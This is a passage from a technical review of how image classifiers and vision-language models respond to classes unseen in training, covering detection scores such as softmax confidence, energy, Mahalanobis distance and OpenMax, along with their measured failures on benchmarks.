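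Training on more classes should make unseen classes easier to detect, because the network learns more features that an unfamiliar object may lack. The researchers trained one network on 10 classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and another on the same 10 plus 80 more. Both had to flag images from the remaining 10 classes, using only the logits of the original 10. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Even with 90 training classes, images from the unseen classes activated fewer features than images from the training classes.

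### What the last layer ignores

The features may contain signs of novelty that don't affect the logits. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that each class's weights are close to zero for many features. These small weights rightly keep a feature that responds to wings from having much effect on the dog logit, but they also hide unusual activity. Suppose the dog weights for three features are 2, 2 and 0, and a typical dog photo has feature values of 2, 2 and 0. Its dog logit is 8. An unfamiliar animal with values of 2, 1.8 and 5 gets a dog logit of 7.6, almost as high, although its third feature is far above a typical dog's.

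The attenuation hypothesis is that a robust system should use the features both before and after multiplication by the weights. The weighted features help label training classes correctly, and the unweighted ones help reject everything else. The COSTARR score compares both sets with their averages for the predicted class and multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. In one example, the researchers compared real members of a single ImageNet class with the unfamiliar images that Hiera-H, a large network, most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 8.96 for the real members and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369.

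Their ablations remove parts of the score to test how much each contributes. The measure below, which has a maximum of 1, is higher when a system labels training-class images correctly and rejects unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images come from NINCO, a dataset designed to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes.

| | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit alone | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of weighted features | 0.365 | 0.807 |
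| Similarity of unweighted features | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR score | 0.699 | 0.812 |

The ResNet-50 results seem to support the hypothesis strongly, but part of the low 0.365 may reflect wrong labels on training-class images, because the three similarity-only versions also choose the label by similarity instead of by the highest logit. On Hiera-H, the weighted features alone scored 0.807, far above the highest logit and only 0.005 below the full score. Most of that gain came from comparing the whole pattern of weighted features with the class average, whereas a logit adds them up into one number. Small weights may hide some useful information, but in Hiera-H much more was lost by adding up the weighted features.

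Rabinowitz and colleagues offer their hypothesis to explain why systems respond only to familiar features, and it is largely compatible with that account. They found that every feature has a high weight for at least one class, so a feature with little weight in the dog logit still has a high weight for some other training class. The third feature in the example might be a wing detector that responds to the animal's large ears. Its activity is unexpected for a dog, but it doesn't mean the network has detected something outside the training classes. A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has many such features, while one trained on six classes has few.

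The papers differ on the size of the feature vectors. Dietterich and Guyer describe shorter vectors for unseen classes, as several earlier studies had. Rabinowitz and colleagues point to other networks in which unseen classes have longer vectors, and see no consistent pattern. Unseen classes therefore often have shorter vectors, but not in every network.

An unusual property that affects neither the logits nor the features can only be detected from the input. In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) used a type of network whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map. The map shows which parts of the image the computation used, and they used its mismatch with the image as a novelty score. Adding this to a score based on familiar features reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since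 the pixels contained evidence that was missing from the features.

### Labels often match the nearest training example

A cat-dog classifier must label a fox as a cat or a dog. If the model has an output for fox but saw no foxes in training, training has usually pushed that logit down, so the answer will probably still be one of the training classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, studied which training class the network picks. They removed a class from the training data, trained a network on the rest and gave it images of the missing class. For each of these images, they found the closest training image by pixel differences and recorded how often the network's label matched that training image's label.

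They repeated this for all ten digits in MNIST and for three classes in each of three photo collections. CIFAR-100's classes were merged into 20 broad ones for this experiment, and the ImageNet subset had 100. The table shows average agreement with the nearest training image:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Ordinary training | 49% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
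| Adversarial training | 60% | 36% | 26% | 4% |

The labels are clearly not random, but with ordinary training the nearest image predicts them wrongly about half the time for digits and at least three quarters of the time for photos. Pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity, since photos of two different animals on the same lawn can be closer than two photos of the same animal. The researchers therefore also trained classifiers on feature vectors from a separate network, which had not trained on the missing class either. When they measured distance between those vectors, the nearest image predicted the label correctly 82% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, but only 12% on the ImageNet subset.

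Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for a training image and for every slightly altered version of it, up to a fixed distance. In nearly every comparison, it increased how often an image of the missing class got the same label as its nearest training image. It did this even though nearly all the missing-class images were far outside the small neighborhoods where training fixes labels directly. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each nearest training image to the closest altered version that changed the network's answer. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the missing-class images were closer to the training image than that altered version was.

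When airplanes were the missing class, one form of adversarial training raised agreement on CIFAR-10 from 36% to 52%, but accuracy on the nine training classes fell from 90% to 66%. Higher agreement also doesn't make the answers right, since labeling a fox as a cat or a dog is wrong even if the network does it consistently.

Yang and colleagues also proved that labeling inputs by their nearest examples can take far less data than detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their simplest case uses points on a line. Positive examples usually lie between 1 and 2 but, with a small probability ε, lie between 3 and 4. Negative examples mirror them below zero. A few examples are enough to put the boundary near zero, and every new point between 5 and 6 then gets the label of its nearest neighbors. But a learner needs examples from the rare region to distinguish unfamiliar points between 5 and 6 from familiar ones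 between 3 and 4, and getting them takes on the order of 1/ε examples in total. If ε is one in a thousand, detection takes thousands of examples, while a few dozen are enough for labeling.

### Confidence can approach 100% far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that confidence need not fall as an input moves away from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from the usual linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In such a network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the softmax probability of some class as close to 1 as one likes.

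The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, αx moves in a straight line away from the origin, crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region. There, the difference between any two logits changes at a constant rate. The logit that grows fastest exceeds the others by a margin that increases without limit, so the probability of its class approaches 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region, and normal training almost never produces identical coefficients everywhere.

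A classifier with one input and one ReLU unit shows both the rule and its exception. Let x be the logarithm of an animal's weight, on a scale where cats are near 1 and dogs near 3. The unit computes h = max(0, x). The cat logit is 4 − h and the dog logit is h, so the dog logit minus the cat logit is 2h − 4.

| Animal | x | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | −5 | Cat | 98.2% |
| Cat | 1 | Cat | 88.1% |
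| Dog | 3 | Dog | 88.1% |
| Pony | 5 | Dog | 99.8% |
| Whale | 10 | Dog | 99.99999% |

The classifier assigns "dog" a higher confidence for a whale than for a dog. Below zero, h is 0 and both logits are constant, so the theorem's condition fails and confidence stays at 98.2% for a mouse and anything lighter, rather than approaching 100%.

Dividing a ReLU network's logits by a temperature only means that its confidence approaches 100% farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from the distances to training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. The high confidence therefore comes from how ReLU networks extrapolate, and not all classifiers have it.

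The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't move away from the origin forever. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. This scaling usually took pixels outside the valid range, but when the researchers moved the images back into that range, over 98% of them still got more than 95% confidence. Networks can therefore give very confident labels to valid images that are far from any photo.

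They also measured average confidence on ordinary pictures from unseen classes and on smoothed random noise:

| Trained on | Test images from training classes | Unseen classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 82.1% (handwritten letters) | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 76.4% (CIFAR-100) | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 56.0% (CIFAR-10) | 61.4% |

Average confidence was lower on unseen classes in every row, but the confidence scores for seen and unseen classes overlapped heavily. For the CIFAR-10 network, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of images from the training classes also accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images.

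The CIFAR-10 network was also more confident about noise than about photos from unseen classes, so greater distance from the training data doesn't guarantee lower confidence. Hein and colleagues removed this fault by training the network to give every class equal probability on noise. Confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photos stayed at 76.4%, which shows that correcting a network's behavior on very distant inputs can leave its behavior on real unseen classes unchanged.

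### Predictions can drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions on average moved towards a constant answer, which was close to the best a model could give without using the input.

Which constant is best depends on the loss. Suppose that 90% of a spam filter's training messages are legitimate and 10% are spam, and that the filter must give every message the same probability q of being legitimate. Its average cross-entropy loss is

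−0.9 ln(q) − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so q = 0.9. The loss is then 0.325, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.470 at q = 0.99. In general, the best constant guess under cross-entropy is the frequency of each class in the training data.

Drifting towards this guess makes a classifier less confident when it has many equally common classes. With ten such classes, the guess gives each one 10%. In the spam filter, the drift produces 90% confidence that an unfamiliar message is legitimate, which is wrong if the message is a new kind of fraud. A class absent from training has a training frequency of zero, so the constant guess gives it no probability, and drifting towards that guess can never favor the right answer.

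Kang and colleagues tested the tendency on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar the new data were by training a second, simple classifier to distinguish the new data from the training data. The more easily it did so, the closer the original network's predictions usually were to the constant guess. The new data included noisy photos, sketches, and reviews by other customers, but their labels always came from the training classes. The closest case to an unseen class was a pair of datasets whose test pictures showed new subtypes of familiar categories. The experiments therefore mostly concern covariate shift, and applying their result to new classes is an extrapolation.

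The researchers found that features of unfamiliar inputs lined up less well with the directions that the next layer's weights respond to. The signal shrank from layer to layer, so the output depended mostly on the constants that each layer adds. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, the output was close to the best constant guess. Dietterich and Guyer's unseen objects activated fewer features, so they would plausibly shrink the signal in the same way.

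Two of their exceptions show what happens when an unfamiliar input activates the features strongly. Digits altered to fool a network produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. A model that estimates age from photos of faces drifted towards its constant guess when the photos were blurred, but when they contained speckled noise it predicted higher ages instead, perhaps because it responded to the rough texture as if it were wrinkles.

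Developers can also choose a loss for which the best constant output is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As the photos became noisier, this network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined.

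### Reconciling the theorem with the drift

The theorem and the experiments move inputs away from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by ever larger numbers. Eventually the set of active units stops changing, and their outputs grow with the input. The experiments blur a photo or add noise to it, which changes the pattern but keeps the pixel values within their normal range. The features that the old pattern activated then tend to weaken. A real photo of a fox is also a new pattern with pixel values in the normal range, so it resembles the photos in the experiments more closely, but its features are not guaranteed to be weak.

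Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) discuss the same conflict in *Exactness at Inference* and propose further conditions. They expect divergence in networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs and don't use normalization, which rescales the values inside a network. For example, a ReLU network that has learned the curve x² between −3 and 3 continues in a straight line beyond 3, so its predictions fall further below the curve as x increases. They expect drift towards a constant in networks with many inputs, normalization layers or a softmax output.

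The number of inputs probably matters. With one input, as in the animal-weight example, a value can move away from the data in only two directions, and the trained weights usually respond to both. With thousands of pixels, the weights respond strongly to relatively few directions, and most changes to an image are in other directions.

The other two conditions explain less. A softmax output cannot exceed 1, but this bound doesn't remove the conflict, because the theorem is only that the output can approach 1. Kang and colleagues found similar drift in networks with and without normalization, so drift doesn't require it. But the theorem does depend on the type of normalization. Batch normalization uses fixed constants once training is over, so the logits still grow along a straight line. Layer normalization rescales the values for each input separately, which cancels much of the effect of multiplying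 the input, so the proof no longer holds.

Many current networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the theorem doesn't cover. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks on x², and 14 of them diverged in both directions. Replacing ReLU with a smoother unit therefore doesn't by itself prevent divergence, though these were regression networks with a single input, not image classifiers.

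### Similar accuracy, different errors

It would be wrong to call a network's response to unseen classes random. Across many images, one can forecast weaker features, lower confidence and a better-than-chance match with the nearest training example. Accuracy on the training classes, however, gives almost no information about how strongly any of this will hold for a particular unseen class. Yang and colleagues' results for four digits, each removed from the training data of a different network, make this plain:

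| Digit missing from training | Accuracy on the other nine digits | Missing-digit images labeled like the nearest training image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 57.7% |

The networks are almost equally accurate, but the rule correctly predicts the label for three quarters of the 4s and fails for nearly three quarters of the 1s. Its average success rate over all ten missing digits, 49%, would be a poor forecast for either digit. Yang and colleagues suggest that the resemblance between 4s and 9s may play a part, but they have no clear explanation for the variation. Methods for rejecting unseen classes also perform unevenly. *GHOST*, which introduces one such method, reports that performance can vary dramatically from class to class, a difference that overall figures don't show.

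## Scores meant to flag unseen classes, and their errors

Most detection scores use the logits or features of a trained network, so developers can add one to an existing classifier without retraining it. But the network has only learned to tell its training classes apart, so the scores measure how clearly it favors one label or how unusual the features are, which is not the same as whether the class is new. They still catch many unseen classes, but they fail on those that produce the same logits or features as a training class, and no threshold can fix that.

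### Scores based on the logits

The reasoning behind the maximum softmax probability is that a network should be less confident about an image that fits none of its classes. The maximum logit is the highest logit before the softmax. The energy score combines all the logits:

energy score = log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

Some papers put a minus sign in front, but here a higher number means a more familiar input, as with the other two scores. The rationale is to treat exp(logit of c) as a measure of how common such an input is among examples of class c, so that the sum measures how common it is in all the training data.

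Suppose a cat-dog classifier produces these logits for three photos:

| Photo | Cat and dog logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 10 and 6 | 98.2% | 10 | 10.02 |
| Blurry cat or dog | 10 and 9 | 73.1% | 10 | 10.31 |
| Airplane | 4 and 0 | 98.2% | 4 | 4.02 |

Both airplane logits are exactly 6 lower than those for the clear cat photo. The softmax discards this difference, so the two photos get the same probability, while the other two scores keep it. The maximum softmax probability also ranks the blurry animal as the least familiar of the three, although it belongs to a training class. A simple identity connects the scores:

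log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score

Adding the same number to every logit raises both terms on the right by that number, so it cancels out.

The discarded number isn't always useful. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 6 to both logits for a training photo wouldn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't directly reward high logits on familiar inputs. According to the familiarity hypothesis, logits are high on these inputs because familiar objects activate more features.

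In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the scores on 14 networks, with ImageNet's classes as the known ones. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images and counted how many unseen-class images it also accepted. On pictures of textures, the maximum logit accepted fewer images than the maximum softmax probability for every network (54.4% against 66.2% for ResNet-50). On ImageNet-OOD, a harder collection with classes closer to ImageNet's own, the maximum logit accepted more images for most networks (80.4% against 77.4% for ResNet-50).

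### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out the calculation. The developer runs the training images through the network and averages the feature vectors of each class c to get its mean, μ_c. The developer also computes one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which ones vary together. The squared distance from a new input to class c is

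d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the score is minus the smallest of these distances.

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little within each class. Suppose two uncorrelated features have within-class standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the nearest class mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, which is typical. The same difference in only the second feature gives (2/0.5)² = 16. The method assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed and that all classes have the same covariance.

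A later version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to the same length. Kim and Yoon add a second signal to it, the variance of an image's distances to the class means. This variance tends to be lower for an unseen-class image, because a training-class image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which gives a network an output for "unknown" without retraining it. OpenMax uses the pattern across all the logits. A photo of a hammerhead shark usually raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. An image that raises the hammerhead logit but not the logits of related classes is therefore suspicious.

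For each class, the developer averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly. The next step is to measure how far these images lie from the average and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. For a new image, the fitted curve gives each class a number W between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the image lies farther from the class average than almost any training image. OpenMax then reduces the ten highest logits:

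new logit = logit × (1 − r × W)

The factor r is 0.9 for the highest logit and falls in equal steps to 0 for the tenth. The logit for "unknown" is the sum of the amounts removed. If the highest logit is 10 and its W is 0.8, that logit becomes 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8, and the other 7.2 goes to "unknown". A softmax over all the classes plus "unknown" gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

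Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network. They used 50,000 images from ImageNet's classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a threshold on the softmax probability did.

Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but their proof uses distance between logit vectors, not between images, so OpenMax can still accept an unseen class whose logits match the pattern of a known class. They acknowledge that the method probably won't reject a class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another kind of shark.

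### What the scores actually measure

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach shares this weakness. Logit scores measure whether the model is unsure which of its labels fits, and feature scores measure whether the features are atypical. Neither measures whether the class is new, which is what a developer wants to know.

In their clearest example, they trained a ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR-10 classes for airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of test images from these classes correctly. They then gave it dog photos. Training hadn't rewarded the network for learning features that separate dogs from cats, and the dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Logit scores have the same problem, since they are calculated from the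 same features.

A second small network, trained on cars and trucks, labeled dogs as trucks nearly as confidently as it labeled real trucks. This can happen in large networks too. Every logit score that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet networks performed close to chance at detecting an unseen class of striped textures.

Images from familiar classes can also produce uncertain predictions. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label fits. Uncertainty is appropriate for these photos, but a low maximum softmax probability then marks them as new. The AUROC for separating only these photos from ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6.

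Across the 14 networks and three collections of unseen classes, a maximum-softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of the unseen-class images on average. The rates were even higher for BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its thresholds accepted 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI and 83% to 88% from QNLI, both new datasets. However, the SNLI result is not evidence about unseen classes, because SNLI has the same three labels as BART's training data and a good model should accept and answer its examples.

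### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

A feature score can fail because the features contain no sign of the new class, or because the score gives that sign too little weight. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both known and unseen images. They trained one for each of four ImageNet networks and each collection of unseen classes, then tested it on other images from the same two sources. An ordinary detector has no examples of the unseen classes, so the researchers treat the oracle's AUROC as the best any feature score could achieve, and its shortfall from 1 as the error due to indistinguishable features.

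They then measured the error due to irrelevant features. They reduced the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions along which the known and unseen images together varied most, and kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This error is the gain in AUROC over using all the features, and it averaged more than 10 points.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75 with all the features and 0.87 with the selected directions, and the oracle reaches 0.92. The total error is then 0.25, of which 0.08 comes from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.05 from other causes.

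For vision transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all the error that wasn't due to indistinguishable features. Developers can't just delete the irrelevant features in advance, because which features are useful depends on the unseen class. In one transformer, the directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made it harder to detect textures and the species photos in iNaturalist.

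The oracle is linear, so a more flexible rule might separate features that it can't. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling its error irreducible. The oracle may also be too demanding a standard, because a classifier trained on one unseen collection can learn to recognize that collection instead of novelty in general.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect with a similar linear classifier. When they trained it on other images from the collection used in the test, its average AUROC was 0.989 for ImageNet networks and 0.945 for CIFAR-100 networks. When they trained it only on other unseen collections, the averages fell to 0.917 and 0.747. If Li and colleagues' oracle has the same advantage, part of its lead over ordinary scores comes from knowledge that no detector could have in advance. But the drop also supports Li and colleagues' claim that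 what identifies one unseen class often fails to identify another.

### Larger networks, ensembles and density models

Larger networks and more varied training data reduce the error, but only slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5 points of error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD. Some smaller networks seemed to improve suddenly after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, but ImageNet-OOD's pictures come from that larger collection, so the test classes were no longer new to these networks.

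Adding a logit score to a feature score helped some networks detect textures but brought no clear gain on the other two collections, perhaps because the two scores often fail on the same images.

Another approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited photos of cats and dogs, they argue, the networks would agree even on a fox, which belongs to neither class. To illustrate this, they estimated the uncertainty in the weights of only the last layer, and detection got worse as they added training data. The argument is less convincing for whole networks, because two networks can agree on every photo of a cat or dog and still compute different features for a fox. More photos of cats and dogs therefore need not remove their disagreement about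 foxes.

Developers can also train a model to estimate p(x), how common an input x is in the training data, and flag inputs for which it is low. Li and colleagues point out that the best test for novelty is the ratio p(x | unseen) / p(x), which also depends on what the unseen inputs look like. In their example, x is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unseen inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, assigns larger numbers a lower p(x) and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the unseen inputs happen to lie on the right, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

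### Training on outliers

Since features learned from the training classes alone may not reveal a new class, some methods also train on outliers, which are examples from outside those classes. Outlier exposure teaches the network to give all its classes equal probability on these examples. With K classes, the loss is

loss = cross-entropy on training examples + α × average over outliers of [−(1/K) × sum over c of log p(c)]

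where α sets how much the outliers count. With four classes, the term in brackets is lowest, at 1.39, when each class gets 25%. It rises to 3.46 if one class gets 97% and the others get 1% each. The entropic open-set loss, which Dhamija and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the same term for outliers, so the same arguments apply to both methods.

Equal probabilities can serve as an extra answer meaning "none of these", so Li and colleagues' objection that the network still has outputs only for its training classes is not very persuasive. The outlier term also encourages the network to learn features that separate outliers from the training classes, which ordinary training doesn't.

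Their experimental objections are stronger. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six unseen collections but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photos. It also lowered accuracy on the training classes, and by more than 10% when the pictures came from other sources or contained noise and blur. The result is still favorable overall for someone mainly worried about new classes, but the loss of accuracy is serious if the classifier must also handle bad weather or a new camera. The test covered only one network design, one set of outliers and one value of α.

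Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are easy to collect, but faults are rare, so a varied set of recordings of faulty machines may not exist.

The other option is to add an "unknown" class and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues tested this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the method works only if the outliers closely resemble the unseen classes that appear in use.

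Two outlier classes are too few to support such a general conclusion. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 extra training classes suggests that broad training data can help a network detect classes that the data don't include. Still, no developer can be sure the data are broad enough, an objection Scheirer and colleagues also raised in 2013.

### How well the scores work on benchmarks

Li and colleagues found failures in these scores, but some of their examples use networks with only two or three classes. Scores do much better on average. Lee and Kang tested a score that compares the smallest Mahalanobis distance with the variance of the distances and needs no unseen examples or tuning. Its average AUROC was 0.891 over 11 ImageNet networks and 0.808 over six CIFAR-100 designs.

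Features from a network that didn't train on the classifier's labels can do better still. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses features from DINOv3, a family of image networks trained without labels, and reports average AUROCs of 0.984 to 0.994 for the Mahalanobis distance on nine detection tasks. This partly answers Li and colleagues, because such features aren't limited to what separates the training classes. But the AUROC was 1.000 on at least five of the nine tasks, so many were probably easy. On the hardest task, the smallest network reached only 0.864.

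Some tests are known to be too easy. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes older ImageNet-based tests as saturated, in one case because the known and unseen classes were too different. Benchmark errors can also make a score look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of 0.326 to a training class that had ended up among the "unseen" ones.

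Other results are too favorable because the developers used part of the test collection to build the detector. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.948 for a system built on CIFAR-10. One of the three test collections, photos of house numbers, also supplied 5,000 other images for training the system's final stage. Lee and Kang found that training on such images usually inflates the result, but that choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection does not.

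Results for text are just as uneven. Hofmann and colleagues developed a score that compares individual words or word fragments instead of averaging over the whole text. For a model that summarizes news, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts let through 4.7% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. For a translation model, the rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. The unfamiliar texts came from other sources, such as online forums and chats, so these figures don't directly measure performance on unseen classes.

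A score with an AUROC near 0.9 is useful for choosing which images a person should check first. It is much less suitable as the only protection against a particular dangerous class, because a score with a good average AUROC can still do no better than chance on that class.

### Vision-language models with a fixed list of names

Vision-language models such as CLIP seem to avoid the problem because they learn from huge collections of images and captions. To classify an image, the model converts the image and each name on a list into vectors, usually after putting the name in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". It then picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. A user can create a new output by adding a name to the list, without any training.

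Once the list of class names is fixed, however, the model has to choose from it. If the only names are "cat" and "dog", airplane is a novel class even if the model saw thousands of airplanes in pre-training, and the model will label a photo of one "cat" or "dog".

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the confidence of six models could separate correct answers from errors on images whose class name was missing. Each model classified 50,000 ImageNet images twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second round was wrong. For the five models with a softmax, the maximum softmax probability separated the first round's correct answers from the second round's errors with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers,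 about half of all accepted answers were errors.

The raw similarity between image and name was a worse score than the softmax probability for all five. For CLIP, raw similarity had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the softmax probability. So the overall level of similarity, which softmax discards, did not help on its own.

A longer list of names isn't a complete solution either. Miller and colleagues found that it did not solve the problem of missing names, and that adding more and more names lowered accuracy because the model confused them with the right ones.

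Newer detectors built on CLIP still perform worse when an unseen class resembles the listed ones. *COOkeD* (2025) compares five of them and finds a wide gap in performance between similar ("near") and dissimilar ("far") unseen classes. When the listed classes were textures, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on near unseen classes. Combining CLIP with a classifier trained on the listed classes narrowed the gap.

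Models that answer in words have a similar weakness. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, gave multimodal models from 2024 and 2025 multiple-choice questions about videos, with the correct option removed. Under ordinary instructions to choose an answer, no model pointed out in more than 2.4% of cases that every option was wrong, perhaps partly because the models were following the instructions. When the researchers added a "None of the above" option, the best result was 60.6%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the two question sets, and most models scored below 35%. Asking two of the models to check each option step by step raised their rates, in one case from 17.4% to 48.2%.

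A model may be able to recognize a class that is missing from its list if given the class's name. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Remains OOD?* by pairing about 30,000 images of unusual subjects with correct descriptions and checking whether each model rated the match above a threshold set on ordinary images. The best of 37 models passed on 79.8% of the images and the worst on 1.3%. The threshold was strict, so models might correctly label some of the failed images from a short list. Even so, adding the right name doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

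A model fine-tuned with an incomplete list of class names can keep favoring those names even after the missing ones are added. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adapting a model to unlabeled wildlife photos using the names of only some of the species. The model labels the photos itself and then trains on its most confident labels. It can assign the supplied names to photos of the omitted species, and training then reinforces these mistakes. Qin and colleagues reduce the bias toward the supplied names by grouping similar photos and training on the groups as if they were extra names. On a collection of textures, their method's accuracy on the omitted classes was 10 points higher than that of the best existing method.

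## What a test on the training classes can and cannot show

If a share u of the inputs in use comes from unseen classes, a classifier's total error rate is

total error = (1 − u) × (error on training classes) + u × (error on unseen classes)

A test restricted to the training classes measures only the first of these error rates. More test photos make that measurement more precise, but they give no information about u or about the error on unseen classes.

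Suppose the error on training classes is 2% and u is 10%. The training classes contribute 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% to the total error, and the unseen classes contribute between 0% and 10%. If the unseen classes are absent ones, the total could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. If they are novel and the classifier never rejects an input, the total is 11.8%, and about 85% of the errors come from inputs that the test left out.

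A detection score can reduce the errors on novel classes, but it also flags some familiar inputs. Suppose it flags 70% of novel-class inputs and 5% of training-class inputs, and a needless flag counts as an error. With u at 10%, the total error is then at most 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 30% = 9.3%, down from 11.8%. With u at 1%, however, the same detector could raise the total from 3.0% to 7.2%. The detector is certain to reduce the total only if u is above about 7%, and the developer can't find out from a restricted test whether it is.

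Good performance on the training classes does not limit the error on other classes. *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016) explains that the observed classes could all be easy to tell apart while the new ones are nearly indistinguishable, or the reverse. A developer needs more data or an assumption to narrow the range of 1.8% to 11.8%.

### Held-out classes as a sample

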